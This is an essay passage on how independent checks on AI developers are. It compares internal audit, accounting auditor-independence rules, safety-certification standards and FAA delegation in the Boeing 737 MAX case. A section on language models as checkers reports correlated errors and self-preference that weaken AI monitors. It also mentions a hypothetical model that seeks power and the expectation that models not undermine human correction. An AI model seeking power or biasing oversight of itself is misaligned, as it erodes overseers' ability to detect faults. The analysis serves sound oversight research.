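Schuett argues that internal auditors at an AI developer could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to examine whether the company's evaluations are reliable and whether it follows its safety framework. They could also receive warnings from whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might see signs that a model seeks power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could tell the internal auditors without taking confidential information outside the company, and the auditors could then tell the board.

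Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, although well-run companies may be more likely to have good internal auditors. The evidence is thinner for AI developers, since none appeared to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote. Schuett does point to OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Board members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. The episode shows how much can depend on what a board knows, although, as Schuett acknowledges, nobody can tell whether an internal audit function would have changed what happened.

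Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the function. An in-house team has continuity and secure access, but outsiders may see its work as "marking one's own homework". An external provider looks more independent and brings experience from other companies, but it knows less about the developer's systems, and the company has to share sensitive data with it. They prefer a permanent internal head who brings in outside specialists. These choices affect the quality of the work, but it is still not a third-party check if the company directs it.

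### Informing the board and convincing outsiders

A good internal audit function removes much of management's control over the people who check it, but the company still controls them. The Institute's standards define independence as freedom from conditions that could bias the function's work, and they protect it mainly by having the function report directly to the board. The board is still part of the company. It has a say in who leads the function, and it receives the findings and can keep them confidential.

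The value of an internal audit therefore depends on who is relying on it. The board gets information that does not come from the managers responsible for the work. Governments and the public get, at best, the company's account of what its auditors told the board. Who sits on the board makes some difference. Schuett notes, for example, that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Directors who do not owe their seats to investors may act more readily on bad news, but outsiders still have to take the company's word for what the board heard and did.

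Even the board can receive misleading information. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and recommends outside auditors as a complement. Internal auditors may also examine procedures when the fault is technical. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit reporting company Equifax, which had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but had failed to fix known vulnerabilities that attackers then exploited.

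The internal audit profession's own standards call for someone outside the company to assess each internal audit function at least once every five years. This assessor examines how well the auditors work, but does not verify each claim the company makes.

A company's own staff can find faults, fix them before a release and warn the board. Their checks may well prevent more harm than outside audits do, because staff who find a fault can act on it the same day. But outsiders see only the company's description of these checks, so they have little reason to trust the company because of them.

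Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company's models should behave and why. In it, Anthropic writes that it has internal mechanisms intended to keep its own official channels from training and deploying Claude in harmful ways. It also hopes to strengthen its policies, including in ways that "make it easier for external parties to trust Anthropic's conduct". Anthropic thus treats outside trust as a separate aim from preventing harm, and one it still has to work on. The mechanisms may be very effective, but readers cannot judge because the passage does not describe them.

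In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human correction even if Claude's values are good, because humans cannot yet verify whether they are. Anthropic explains that people usually trust an individual or system to the extent that they have insight into its intentions and abilities, from direct checks, a track record or both. By the same reasoning, outsiders should base their trust in Anthropic, or any other developer, on what they can check, even if its staff have excellent intentions.

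### Mistakes that honest checkers share

Even if every employee reported every fault they found, a company's checks could all miss the same fault, because people with the same training, tools and assumptions tend to overlook the same things.

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 1 percent of the time. If their misses are correlated, the probability is

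*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is each checker's probability of missing a fault and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 percent. A second checker with independent misses would catch 90 percent of the faults that the first one missed. With the correlation, the second checker catches only 45 percent of them.

Once a company has two checkers, adding more may barely help. Suppose its systems have 1,900 faults, and nobody at the company would recognise 100 of them as faults. Each checker also misses 5 percent of the other 1,800, independently of the others. On average, one checker misses 190 faults, or 10 percent, and two checkers both miss 104.5, or 5.5 percent. A third checker lowers the average only to about 100.2, and no number of colleagues can bring it below 100. If each checker still missed 10 percent but all misses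 were independent, three checkers would together overlook about two faults.

Anthropic's February report overlooked the company's contractor platforms despite an internal review. The authors and reviewers may have shared a mistaken idea of where unfiltered models were running, which would explain the gap even if no one was reluctant to report it.

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. Engineers can make a critical system more reliable by having several people write the same program and letting the programs vote on each answer. This works best if the programs rarely fail on the same input. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, without working together.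 The program processed simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07 percent. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

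Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how this could happen to programmers who never spoke to each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ* be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on a particular input. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of *θ*² across inputs, which equals the square of the average *θ* plus the variance of *θ*. If all inputs were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the failures would be independent, but any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common than independence would predict.

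Student programs differ greatly from safety reviews at an AI company, but Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to any checkers who find the same things difficult, including outsiders. An auditor who has never worked for the developer may miss the same faults as the developer's staff, because the faults are subtle or because everyone in the field learned the same methods. Freedom from the company's control protects an auditor against pressure, but to avoid shared mistakes the auditor also needs different methods and assumptions. An outsider who only repeats the developer's tests can catch errors in how the developer ran them, but may miss a risk that the tests never covered. A correlated check is still worth having. In the example above, the second checker cuts the share of missed faults from 10 percent to 5.5 percent.

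### Language models as checkers

Language models can also check work, including the work of other models, and their mistakes overlap too. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had four options, so models that chose at random among the three wrong answers would have agreed 33 percent of the time. (This is a measure of agreement between wrong answers, so it cannot stand in for *ρ* in the formula above.)

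Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer that uses a competitor's model to check its own may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

Shared errors also affect how models grade each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlapped beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for differences in ability. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to use AI to oversee AI.

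Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models could often recognise their own text and tended to rate it above text of similar quality by others. A model's preference for its own work can be justified if that work is better. To distinguish justified preference from bias, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used mathematical, factual and programming tasks with objectively correct answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. They were wrong less often than weaker models, but when they were wrong, they showed a stronger bias towards their own answer. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias.

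Newer models have since surpassed the ones these studies tested, so the size of the effects may have changed. A model does not need a motive to have the problem the studies identify, because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question correctly may also lack the knowledge to notice its error.

### Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which involves both kinds of self-checking. It covers the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the headline figure for August, which was up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings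 by its own models, so Claude helped rate its own contribution to the work, and Anthropic published the result.

The February figure, which was below 1 percent, is evidence that the raters did not regularly credit Claude with work that people led. If they had, that figure would have been higher, assuming Anthropic used the same raters and the same definition of leading for both months. The comparison cannot rule out an error that grows as people and Claude share more work, because there would then be many more cases in which it is unclear who led.

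Readers also cannot easily tell whether to adjust the figure up or down. A high number might impress customers or support Anthropic's case for slowing AI development, while a low one might reassure regulators. The experiments on self-preference do not settle the direction either, because they measured how models rate the quality of an answer, which is a different task from deciding who led a project.

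The estimate is still useful because outsiders have little else to go on. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, outside evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Outside experts could check this estimate fairly easily. If they rated 400 tasks drawn at random from Anthropic's records, without seeing Claude's ratings, they could estimate the share to within about four percentage points. They would need a clear definition of what it means to lead a task and a complete list of tasks from which to draw the sample themselves.

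Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measurements like these. METR has already studied AI's effect on the company's research from the outside, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

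## How accounting defines an independent auditor

Listed companies, like AI developers, make claims about themselves that outsiders cannot check from what the companies publish. Investors rely on auditors to check these claims, and since the 1930s regulators have specified in detail which ties to a client disqualify an auditor. Most of these rules concern auditors' relationship to the client, not their skill or honesty.

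### The reasonable investor test

In the United States, auditor independence is defined by Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. Under the current text, in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an accountant is not independent if they are in fact incapable of objective and impartial judgment on all the issues in the audit, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they are. An impartial accountant can therefore fail the test, though not because of a baseless rumour, since the test assumes the investor knows the facts.

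When the SEC examines a relationship or service, it starts with four questions:

- Does it give the accountant and the client a shared or conflicting interest? Owning the client's shares does, and so does charging a fee that depends on the result.
- Does it lead the accountant to audit their own work? This happens when an accountant prepares financial statements and then audits them.
- Does it make the accountant act as the client's manager or employee? A seat on the client's board does.
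- Does it make the accountant an advocate for the client? Giving expert testimony to advance the client's side of a lawsuit does.

Rule 2-01 also lists specific relationships that rule out independence, but the list is not exhaustive. It does not mention gifts and entertainment, for example. In answer to a question about them, the SEC staff's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* explains that every accountant must meet the general standard, even when no specific ban covers their conduct.

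### Why employment settles the matter

An accountant is not independent if they have an employment relationship with the client at any point during the audit or the period the accounts cover. Resigning does not immediately make the accountant independent. If a company's bookkeeper leaves in June to join its audit firm, they may not take part in the audit of that year's accounts.

The rule gives an accountant who inherits shares in a client 30 days to sell them, and it lets an accountant have an ordinary car loan from a bank that the firm audits. A firm can also keep its independence if one of its people unknowingly broke a rule, provided that the firm has good controls and corrects the breach promptly. But an employee of the client cannot qualify as independent by showing exceptional skill, a spotless record or a correct result. *ET Section 100*, from the PCAOB, the board that oversees US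 auditors, similarly treats a firm's independence as compromised if one of its partners or professional staff is also the client's director, officer or employee.

An auditor can count as part of a client's management without holding a management title. *The Concept of Independence in Accounting* (Cook, 1950), a speech by the SEC's vice chairman to the accounting profession, describes a member of an audit firm who advised a client's managers on accounting and had some supervisory power over its accounting procedures. He held no office at the client, but the SEC decided that he was in effect its controller and disqualified both him and his firm.

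Cook also explained why the SEC did not simply look for biased auditors. The most dangerous influences are those the accountant does not notice, so an accountant may lack independence "despite the highest professional qualifications and the most complete integrity". Bias is also very hard to prove, because experts often disagree about which accounting method to use, and an auditor who chose the one management wanted may have had good reasons. By 1950 the SEC had disciplined accountants for lack of independence in only three cases, and in all three it could prove what the accountants had been thinking. In one, the accountants gave management a private report that differed materially from the public one.

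The SEC therefore relied on facts it could observe. At first it allowed small shareholdings, up to one percent of the accountant's personal wealth. It then decided that any financial interest should disqualify an auditor, partly because even a small holding could provide a large share of someone's income. Cook conceded that a strict rule excludes some people who would have judged fairly, since a conscientious accountant may even lean against their own interests. He thought this was acceptable because few people can be sure of resisting a temptation they can easily rationalise, and because the public has more confidence in an auditor with no such conflict.

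### The international code and its five threats

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, or IESBA, writes a code of ethics that more than 130 jurisdictions recognise, adopt or use. The 2025 edition appears in ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the rules of a professional body based in London. (According to IESBA's *Now Available* (2025), revisions on the use of outside experts and on sustainability reporting take effect in December 2026.)

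The code requires auditors to have two kinds of independence. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. The detailed rules deal mostly with things outsiders can check, such as jobs, shares, fees and family ties.

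The code's duties of integrity and objectivity apply to every professional accountant, including those who work in a company's finance department. Accountants in public practice must also be independent when they perform audits and other assurance work. A company's own accountant can therefore meet every ethical obligation of the job without being independent of the company.

The code groups the things that can compromise an auditor into five threats.

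| Threat | How it affects the auditor | An example from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the auditor's judgment | The auditor has a direct financial interest in the client |
| Self-review | The auditor does not properly evaluate earlier work by themselves or a colleague | The auditor sets up a client's financial systems, then reports on how well they operate |
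| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers | The auditor lobbies for legislation on the client's behalf |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic or too accepting | A member of the auditor's close family is a director of the client |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | The auditor learns that a promotion depends on accepting an improper accounting treatment |

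An auditor facing a threat to independence can still do the audit if they judge that a reasonable and informed third party would find the threat acceptable. Otherwise, the auditor must remove its cause, reduce it with a safeguard or turn down the work. For example, a review by someone outside the audit team may be enough to address a self-review threat. Under the code, some threats have no adequate safeguard, and the only remedy is then to decline the work or stop it.

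An auditor employed by the client faces threats to independence from self-interest, familiarity and intimidation, and often from self-review. Even with a second reviewer, the client would still control the auditor's job. The code bars an audit firm's partners and employees from serving as directors or officers of a client, rather than leaving the most senior positions to case-by-case judgment.

### How much one client may pay

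Even an outside auditor can come to depend on one client. The code sets its tightest limits for audits of public interest entities, a category that includes listed companies. If such a client provides more than 15 percent of a firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant would sufficiently reduce the threat to its independence. If so, it must arrange that review before issuing the second year's opinion. After five such years, the firm must give up the audit unless there is a compelling public interest reason to stay, such as a lack of other suitable firms, and a regulator or professional body agrees. If the firm stays, an outside accountant must review each further audit before the firm issues its opinion.

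For other clients, the threshold is 30 percent over five years, and the remedy is again an outside review. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year and one client pays it $2 million. If the client is listed, its 20 percent share exceeds the limit, and the firm may eventually have to stop auditing it. If the client is a small private company, the firm can continue without an outside review under these thresholds. An employee who depends on the company for a salary far exceeds both limits.

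The code also forbids a firm to charge audit fees that depend on the outcome or to let sales of other services influence its audit fee. A listed client's fees, and any fee dependence above 15 percent, must be made public, by the auditor if the client does not disclose them.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Many current American rules date from the collapse of Enron, an energy trading company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships and other separate entities to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $586 million. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts for all of those years.

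In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Investors could see the split because SEC rules from late 2000, *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, made companies disclose the other services they bought from their auditors. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit work in the 1990s, and Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, was a former Andersen auditor.

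In its audit for 1997, Andersen proposed corrections that would have reduced Enron's profit by $51 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen accepted the accounts anyway, without telling readers about the problems, on the grounds that the amount was not material. The corrections came to almost half of the $105 million profit Enron reported that year, but Andersen compared them with what Enron earned in more normal years, which made them look small.

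In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert, had objected to some of Enron's transactions. In March, after Enron's managers complained about him, Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

None of this proves the fees caused the audit to fail. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, blamed an error of judgment in one case and said Enron had withheld information in another. Still, Bass's removal is hard to explain except as a concession to an important client.

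A 15 percent limit on fee dependence would not have helped, because Enron provided only roughly 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. But Enron was an enormous client for the Houston office and the partner in charge of the audit. IESBA's code addresses this kind of dependence by a single partner or office and suggests safeguards, but sets no percentage.

Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm, which had employed some 85,000 people, had almost disappeared.

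### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, days after WorldCom, another Andersen client, went bankrupt in an even larger accounting scandal. Companies still pay their auditors under the Act, but it restricts much else about the relationship. Rule 2-01 now contains most of the detailed restrictions.

An auditor may no longer sell its audit clients services such as bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, executive recruitment, investment banking or legal services. The SEC allows some of these if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not cover the results. Most of the bans follow from the four guiding questions. A firm that values a client's property and then audits the balance sheet is checking its own estimate, and a firm that picks the client's finance director is doing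 management's job. Auditors may still give tax advice if the board's audit committee approves it in advance.

The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews its quality must step down after five years and stay away for another five. Other partners with significant roles must take a two-year break after seven years. Rotation limits familiarity, and a partner who overlooks a problem knows that a successor will soon read the files. But the successor works for the same firm and wants to keep the same client. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though it allows some extensions.

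Auditors who want certain senior jobs at a client must first wait. To become the client's chief executive, finance chief or head of internal audit, for example, a member of the audit team must generally have been off the team for the year before the current audit began. If the client hires the person sooner, the audit firm loses its independence and the client needs another auditor, so both have a reason to follow the rule.

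The Act also took the choice of auditor away from the executives whose figures are under review. A listed company's audit committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. Its members are directors who may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee must approve the auditor's services in advance, except for some minor ones. *Auditor independence* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes it unlawful for an auditor to break the provisions on banned services, rotation, the waiting period or committee approval.

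Finally, the Act ended the profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the firms that audit listed companies and can fine or expel them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Its funding comes mainly from fees that listed companies must pay and cannot negotiate.

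PCAOB staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed in their 2024 inspections, down from 46 percent a year earlier. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, and weak evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But even licensed auditors who expect to be inspected seem to fall short fairly often.

### Why accounting lets the client pay

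In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court described what the law expects of an auditor paid by the client. In *United States v. Arthur Young*, the tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's notes on the tax reserves of its client, the oil company Amerada Hess. A lower court had protected the notes, much as the law protects a lawyer's preparation for a case. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that an auditor is not the client's loyal advocate, as a lawyer is, but owes allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. The Court said the auditor's role as a "public watchdog" demands "total independence from the client at all times".

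Amerada paid Arthur Young to audit it, and the Court did not object to the payment. IESBA's code, however, says that a fee negotiated and paid by the client creates a self-interest threat and may create an intimidation threat, though users of accounts generally accept the practice. ACCA members must therefore judge whether the threat is acceptable for each client, considering factors such as who sets the fee and whether an oversight body reviews the firm's work.

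Before Congress first required independent audits in 1933, it considered having the government employ the auditors. As Cook recounts, Senator Alben Barkley, who doubted that accountants could ignore who was paying them, suggested the idea. Arthur Carter, who spoke for the profession, replied that the government could not afford enough auditors. When Barkley asked who would audit the auditors, Carter answered that "our conscience" would.

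There are better arguments for the arrangement than Carter's. Shareholders are the main users of a company's accounts, and because the company's money ultimately belongs to them, they all share the cost when it pays for the audit. If investors had to commission audits themselves, each would have a reason to wait for someone else to do it. An audit firm with many clients can also survive losing one. A listed company, meanwhile, needs its auditor's approval. As the Supreme Court pointed out in *Arthur Young*, an auditor who suspects that management is withholding information can refuse to give a clean opinion, which warns investors of possible trouble.

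Accounting relies on penalties to contain the conflict that remains. Auditors can lose their licence. Investors can sue an auditor over false figures in the documents for a new share issue, and the auditor must show that its investigation was reasonable. Cook argued that an auditor who signs a contract to escape liability for negligence is no longer independent. Since 2002, inspectors have also been able to examine auditors' files. Levitt (2000), who chaired the SEC, described the profession as holding a franchise from Congress that rests on special trust. The law guarantees auditors a market and can impose strict conditions in return.

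Critics reply that these penalties mostly deter deliberate misconduct. Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that the larger problem is unconscious bias, and that an auditor who wants to keep a client will tend to find the client's accounting reasonable. The threat of prison does little to deter an auditor who sincerely believes that $51 million is immaterial. If the ban on consulting had applied to Enron in 2000, Andersen would have lost up to $27 million in fees but would still have had $25 million a year to protect. On this view, the reforms leave the incentive in place, and only changing who hires and pays the auditor would remove it.

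This criticism is persuasive about ambiguous judgments, but weaker where the rules are clear and someone else will read the files.

The case for letting clients pay their auditors also depends on regulators keeping the safeguards strong, and several were under review in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) reported a plan to exempt most listed companies from having an outside auditor test their internal controls. In June, the PCAOB proposed to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reported in September, in *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, that the board had adopted amendments easing its quality control standard. The SEC approved them in November, and the standard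 takes effect on December 15, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, was also reviewing the independence rules but denied that the aim was to weaken them, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026).

Defenders and critics of client payment disagree about whether an outside firm that is licensed, inspected and legally liable may take a client's money. Accountants have already ruled out the client's own staff, and neither side proposes that an employee sign the audit opinion. The arguments for client payment would not support that, partly because a company can dismiss an employee far more quietly than it can replace its auditor.

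## How safety certification grades the independence of assessors

Accounting rules bar a company's own employees from auditing it. Safety standards for dangerous equipment are more flexible. The more harm a failure could do, the more separate the assessor must be from the people who did the work. For a minor hazard, a colleague who had no part in the design may be enough.

### Assessors for industrial equipment and cars

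IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, which limit how often a system may fail when it is needed. For a shutdown system, the limit is just under one time in ten at SIL 1 and below one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

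Before the plant starts running, an assessor has to judge whether the system is safe enough. The standard recognises three kinds of assessor. An independent person had no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has its own management and resources.

Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's table of minimum requirements. An independent person may assess a SIL 1 system. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the more independent option is appropriate when the company has little experience with similar designs, or when the design or its technology is unusually complex or new. Intertek (2026), which sells assessments,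 offers to act as the independent organisation from SIL 3 upwards, although the standard can accept an independent department at SIL 3.

A second table in the standard covers other stages of a system's life, including hazard analysis and operation. It sets the required independence by the consequence of a failure, however unlikely, instead of by the SIL. An independent person is enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury, but if a failure could kill very many people, the assessor must be an independent organisation.

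Even an independent organisation can be part of the same company as the developers. Omron explains that a note in the standard lets a company use its own specialists if their management and resources are separate from those of the main developers. A small company, however, may have to look outside even for an independent person.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. It rates each hazard from ASIL A to ASIL D (for automotive safety integrity level), according to how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could arise, and how easily the driver could control it. Faulty steering usually ranks much higher than a faulty rear light. According to 42how, reviewers must be more independent as the level rises. The standard has four grades of independence:

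- I0: the check is only recommended, but whoever does it must not be the author of the work.
- I1: someone other than the author must do the check.
- I2: the checker must also come from outside the author's team and report to a different manager.
- I3: the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

The table below gives one row from each standard.

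| Row | Lowest level | Second level | Third level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508: is an independent person enough? | SIL 1: yes | SIL 2: yes, unless the design is new or complex | SIL 3: no | SIL 4: no |
| ISO 26262: independence for the functional safety assessment | ASIL A: no requirement | ASIL B: I0 | ASIL C: I2 | ASIL D: I3 |

A carmaker can meet even I3 with its own employees if they work in another department. An engineer from that department can assess the brakes without fearing the head of the brakes department, but both departments answer to the same chief executive.

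ISO 26262 always requires I3 independence for the review of the hazard analysis, even if the analysis concludes that the hazard is trivial. The hazard analysis sets the ASIL, which determines how independent the later checkers have to be. Without this rule, a design team could avoid an independent assessment by rating its own hazard too low.

### Inspection bodies

Inspectors examine items such as lifts, pressure vessels and vehicles to determine whether they meet requirements. ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for the bodies that employ them. Its 2012 edition divided inspection bodies into three types:

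- Type A bodies were third parties with no role in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining the items they inspected.
- Type B bodies were separate, identifiable parts of an organisation that did have such a role, and inspected only for that organisation.
- Type C bodies also belonged to such an organisation, but could inspect for outside customers too, with safeguards to keep the responsibilities apart.

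A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 came out on 27 March 2026, with a three-year transition period, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The main change, according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*, is that inspection bodies now have only two types, A and non-A. CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) adds that both types must be impartial.

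An in-house inspection department can therefore still earn accreditation, which means an outside body has examined its competence and impartiality, but it cannot present itself as Type A. This is a sensible compromise, because customers and regulators can see an inspector's type and insist on Type A where the stakes justify it.

### Separate judgment, management and money

IEEE 1012, a standard from a professional body for engineers, covers how to verify and validate systems, software and hardware. The current revision sets different requirements for different integrity levels (IEEE, 2025). The standard divides independence into three parts, which the National Academies describe as dimensions of a checking team's freedom to work "without interference or restraint".

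Technical independence means that the checkers did not develop the system. They form their own understanding of the problem the system should solve and, where possible, use their own tools. This helps them catch mistakes that honest colleagues would share.

Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to an organisation separate from the project's developers and managers. They choose what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developers' approval.

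Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget. Otherwise, developers who were running late could move the money elsewhere and leave the checkers unable to finish. The National Academies warn that managers facing tight deadlines and budgets may cut back on checking just when large software changes require more of it.

The standard describes several arrangements that meet these conditions to different degrees. The strictest, called classical, has all three kinds of independence and suits systems whose failure could cause deaths. In the internal arrangement, developers use their own staff, preferably people who did not build the system, and all three kinds of independence are weaker.

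NASA built a programme around these ideas, and its *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes definitions from IEEE 1012. The programme has its own facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, far from the centres that run most missions, and its analysts examine software that other people wrote. It belongs to the agency's safety organisation, not to the projects it checks. Its core funding comes from a central safety budget, so a project manager who dislikes a finding cannot cut it.

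Project managers cannot easily avoid the check either. NASA's *SWE-141* makes it compulsory for the agency's highest category of projects, which includes human spaceflight, and for some other projects with important payloads. Only the agency's safety chief can approve an exception, which NASA says protects the checkers from the pressures on a particular project.

NASA justifies the expense with its own experience. Well into the operation of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, new analysts with new tools found problems that could have endangered the crew, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on the software. NASA is defending its own programme, and the example does not show how many of the problems another in-house team would have found. But it fits the evidence that skilled people who work together overlook the same faults.

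NASA still oversees both the developers and the checkers, and when one of its centres writes the software, both answer to the same administrator. Like a company's internal audit, the checking programme mainly serves the people in charge. They have good reason to want honest findings, because the agency can lose the spacecraft if the software fails.

### Why aviation lets manufacturers certify their own aircraft

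Safety standards that accept in-house assessors challenge the view that being on the developer's payroll always rules out independence. US aviation challenges it even more, because a manufacturer's employees certify its aircraft on behalf of the government, even though a mistake can kill hundreds of people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner. US law lets it delegate much of the work to qualified people outside the agency, as it has done for more than 50 years. Since 2009 it has delegated mostly through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which allows a company such as Boeing to have a unit of its own employees inspect, test and approve on the agency's behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), four US manufacturers approved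 about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

One reason for the arrangement is that the people who best understand an airliner's many specialised systems often work for the manufacturer. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason.

The FAA also has far too few people to do the work itself. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

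Aviation's safety record is a reasonable argument for the system, though it cannot show how much delegation contributed. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines made more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death.

Delegation also differs from ordinary self-certification because the FAA writes the requirements, decides which tasks to delegate, and can take them back. It intended to delegate only designs that were well understood, noncritical, or low-risk, and to stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. In principle, US aviation applied a scale like that of IEC 61508, with the government checking the designs at the top.

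### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner first approved in 1967. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down in both crashes.

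The House committee spent 18 months investigating how the plane had won approval. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote its report, which relied on internal documents from Boeing and the FAA as well as interviews.

The FAA delegated far more certification work to Boeing than it first planned. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91. International regulators who reviewed the case found that the FAA had initially kept responsibility for safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too.

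The way Boeing described MCAS may have made this easier. According to an internal record from 2013, if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later pointed out that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee replied that, according to the same record, the name was to be kept only inside the company.

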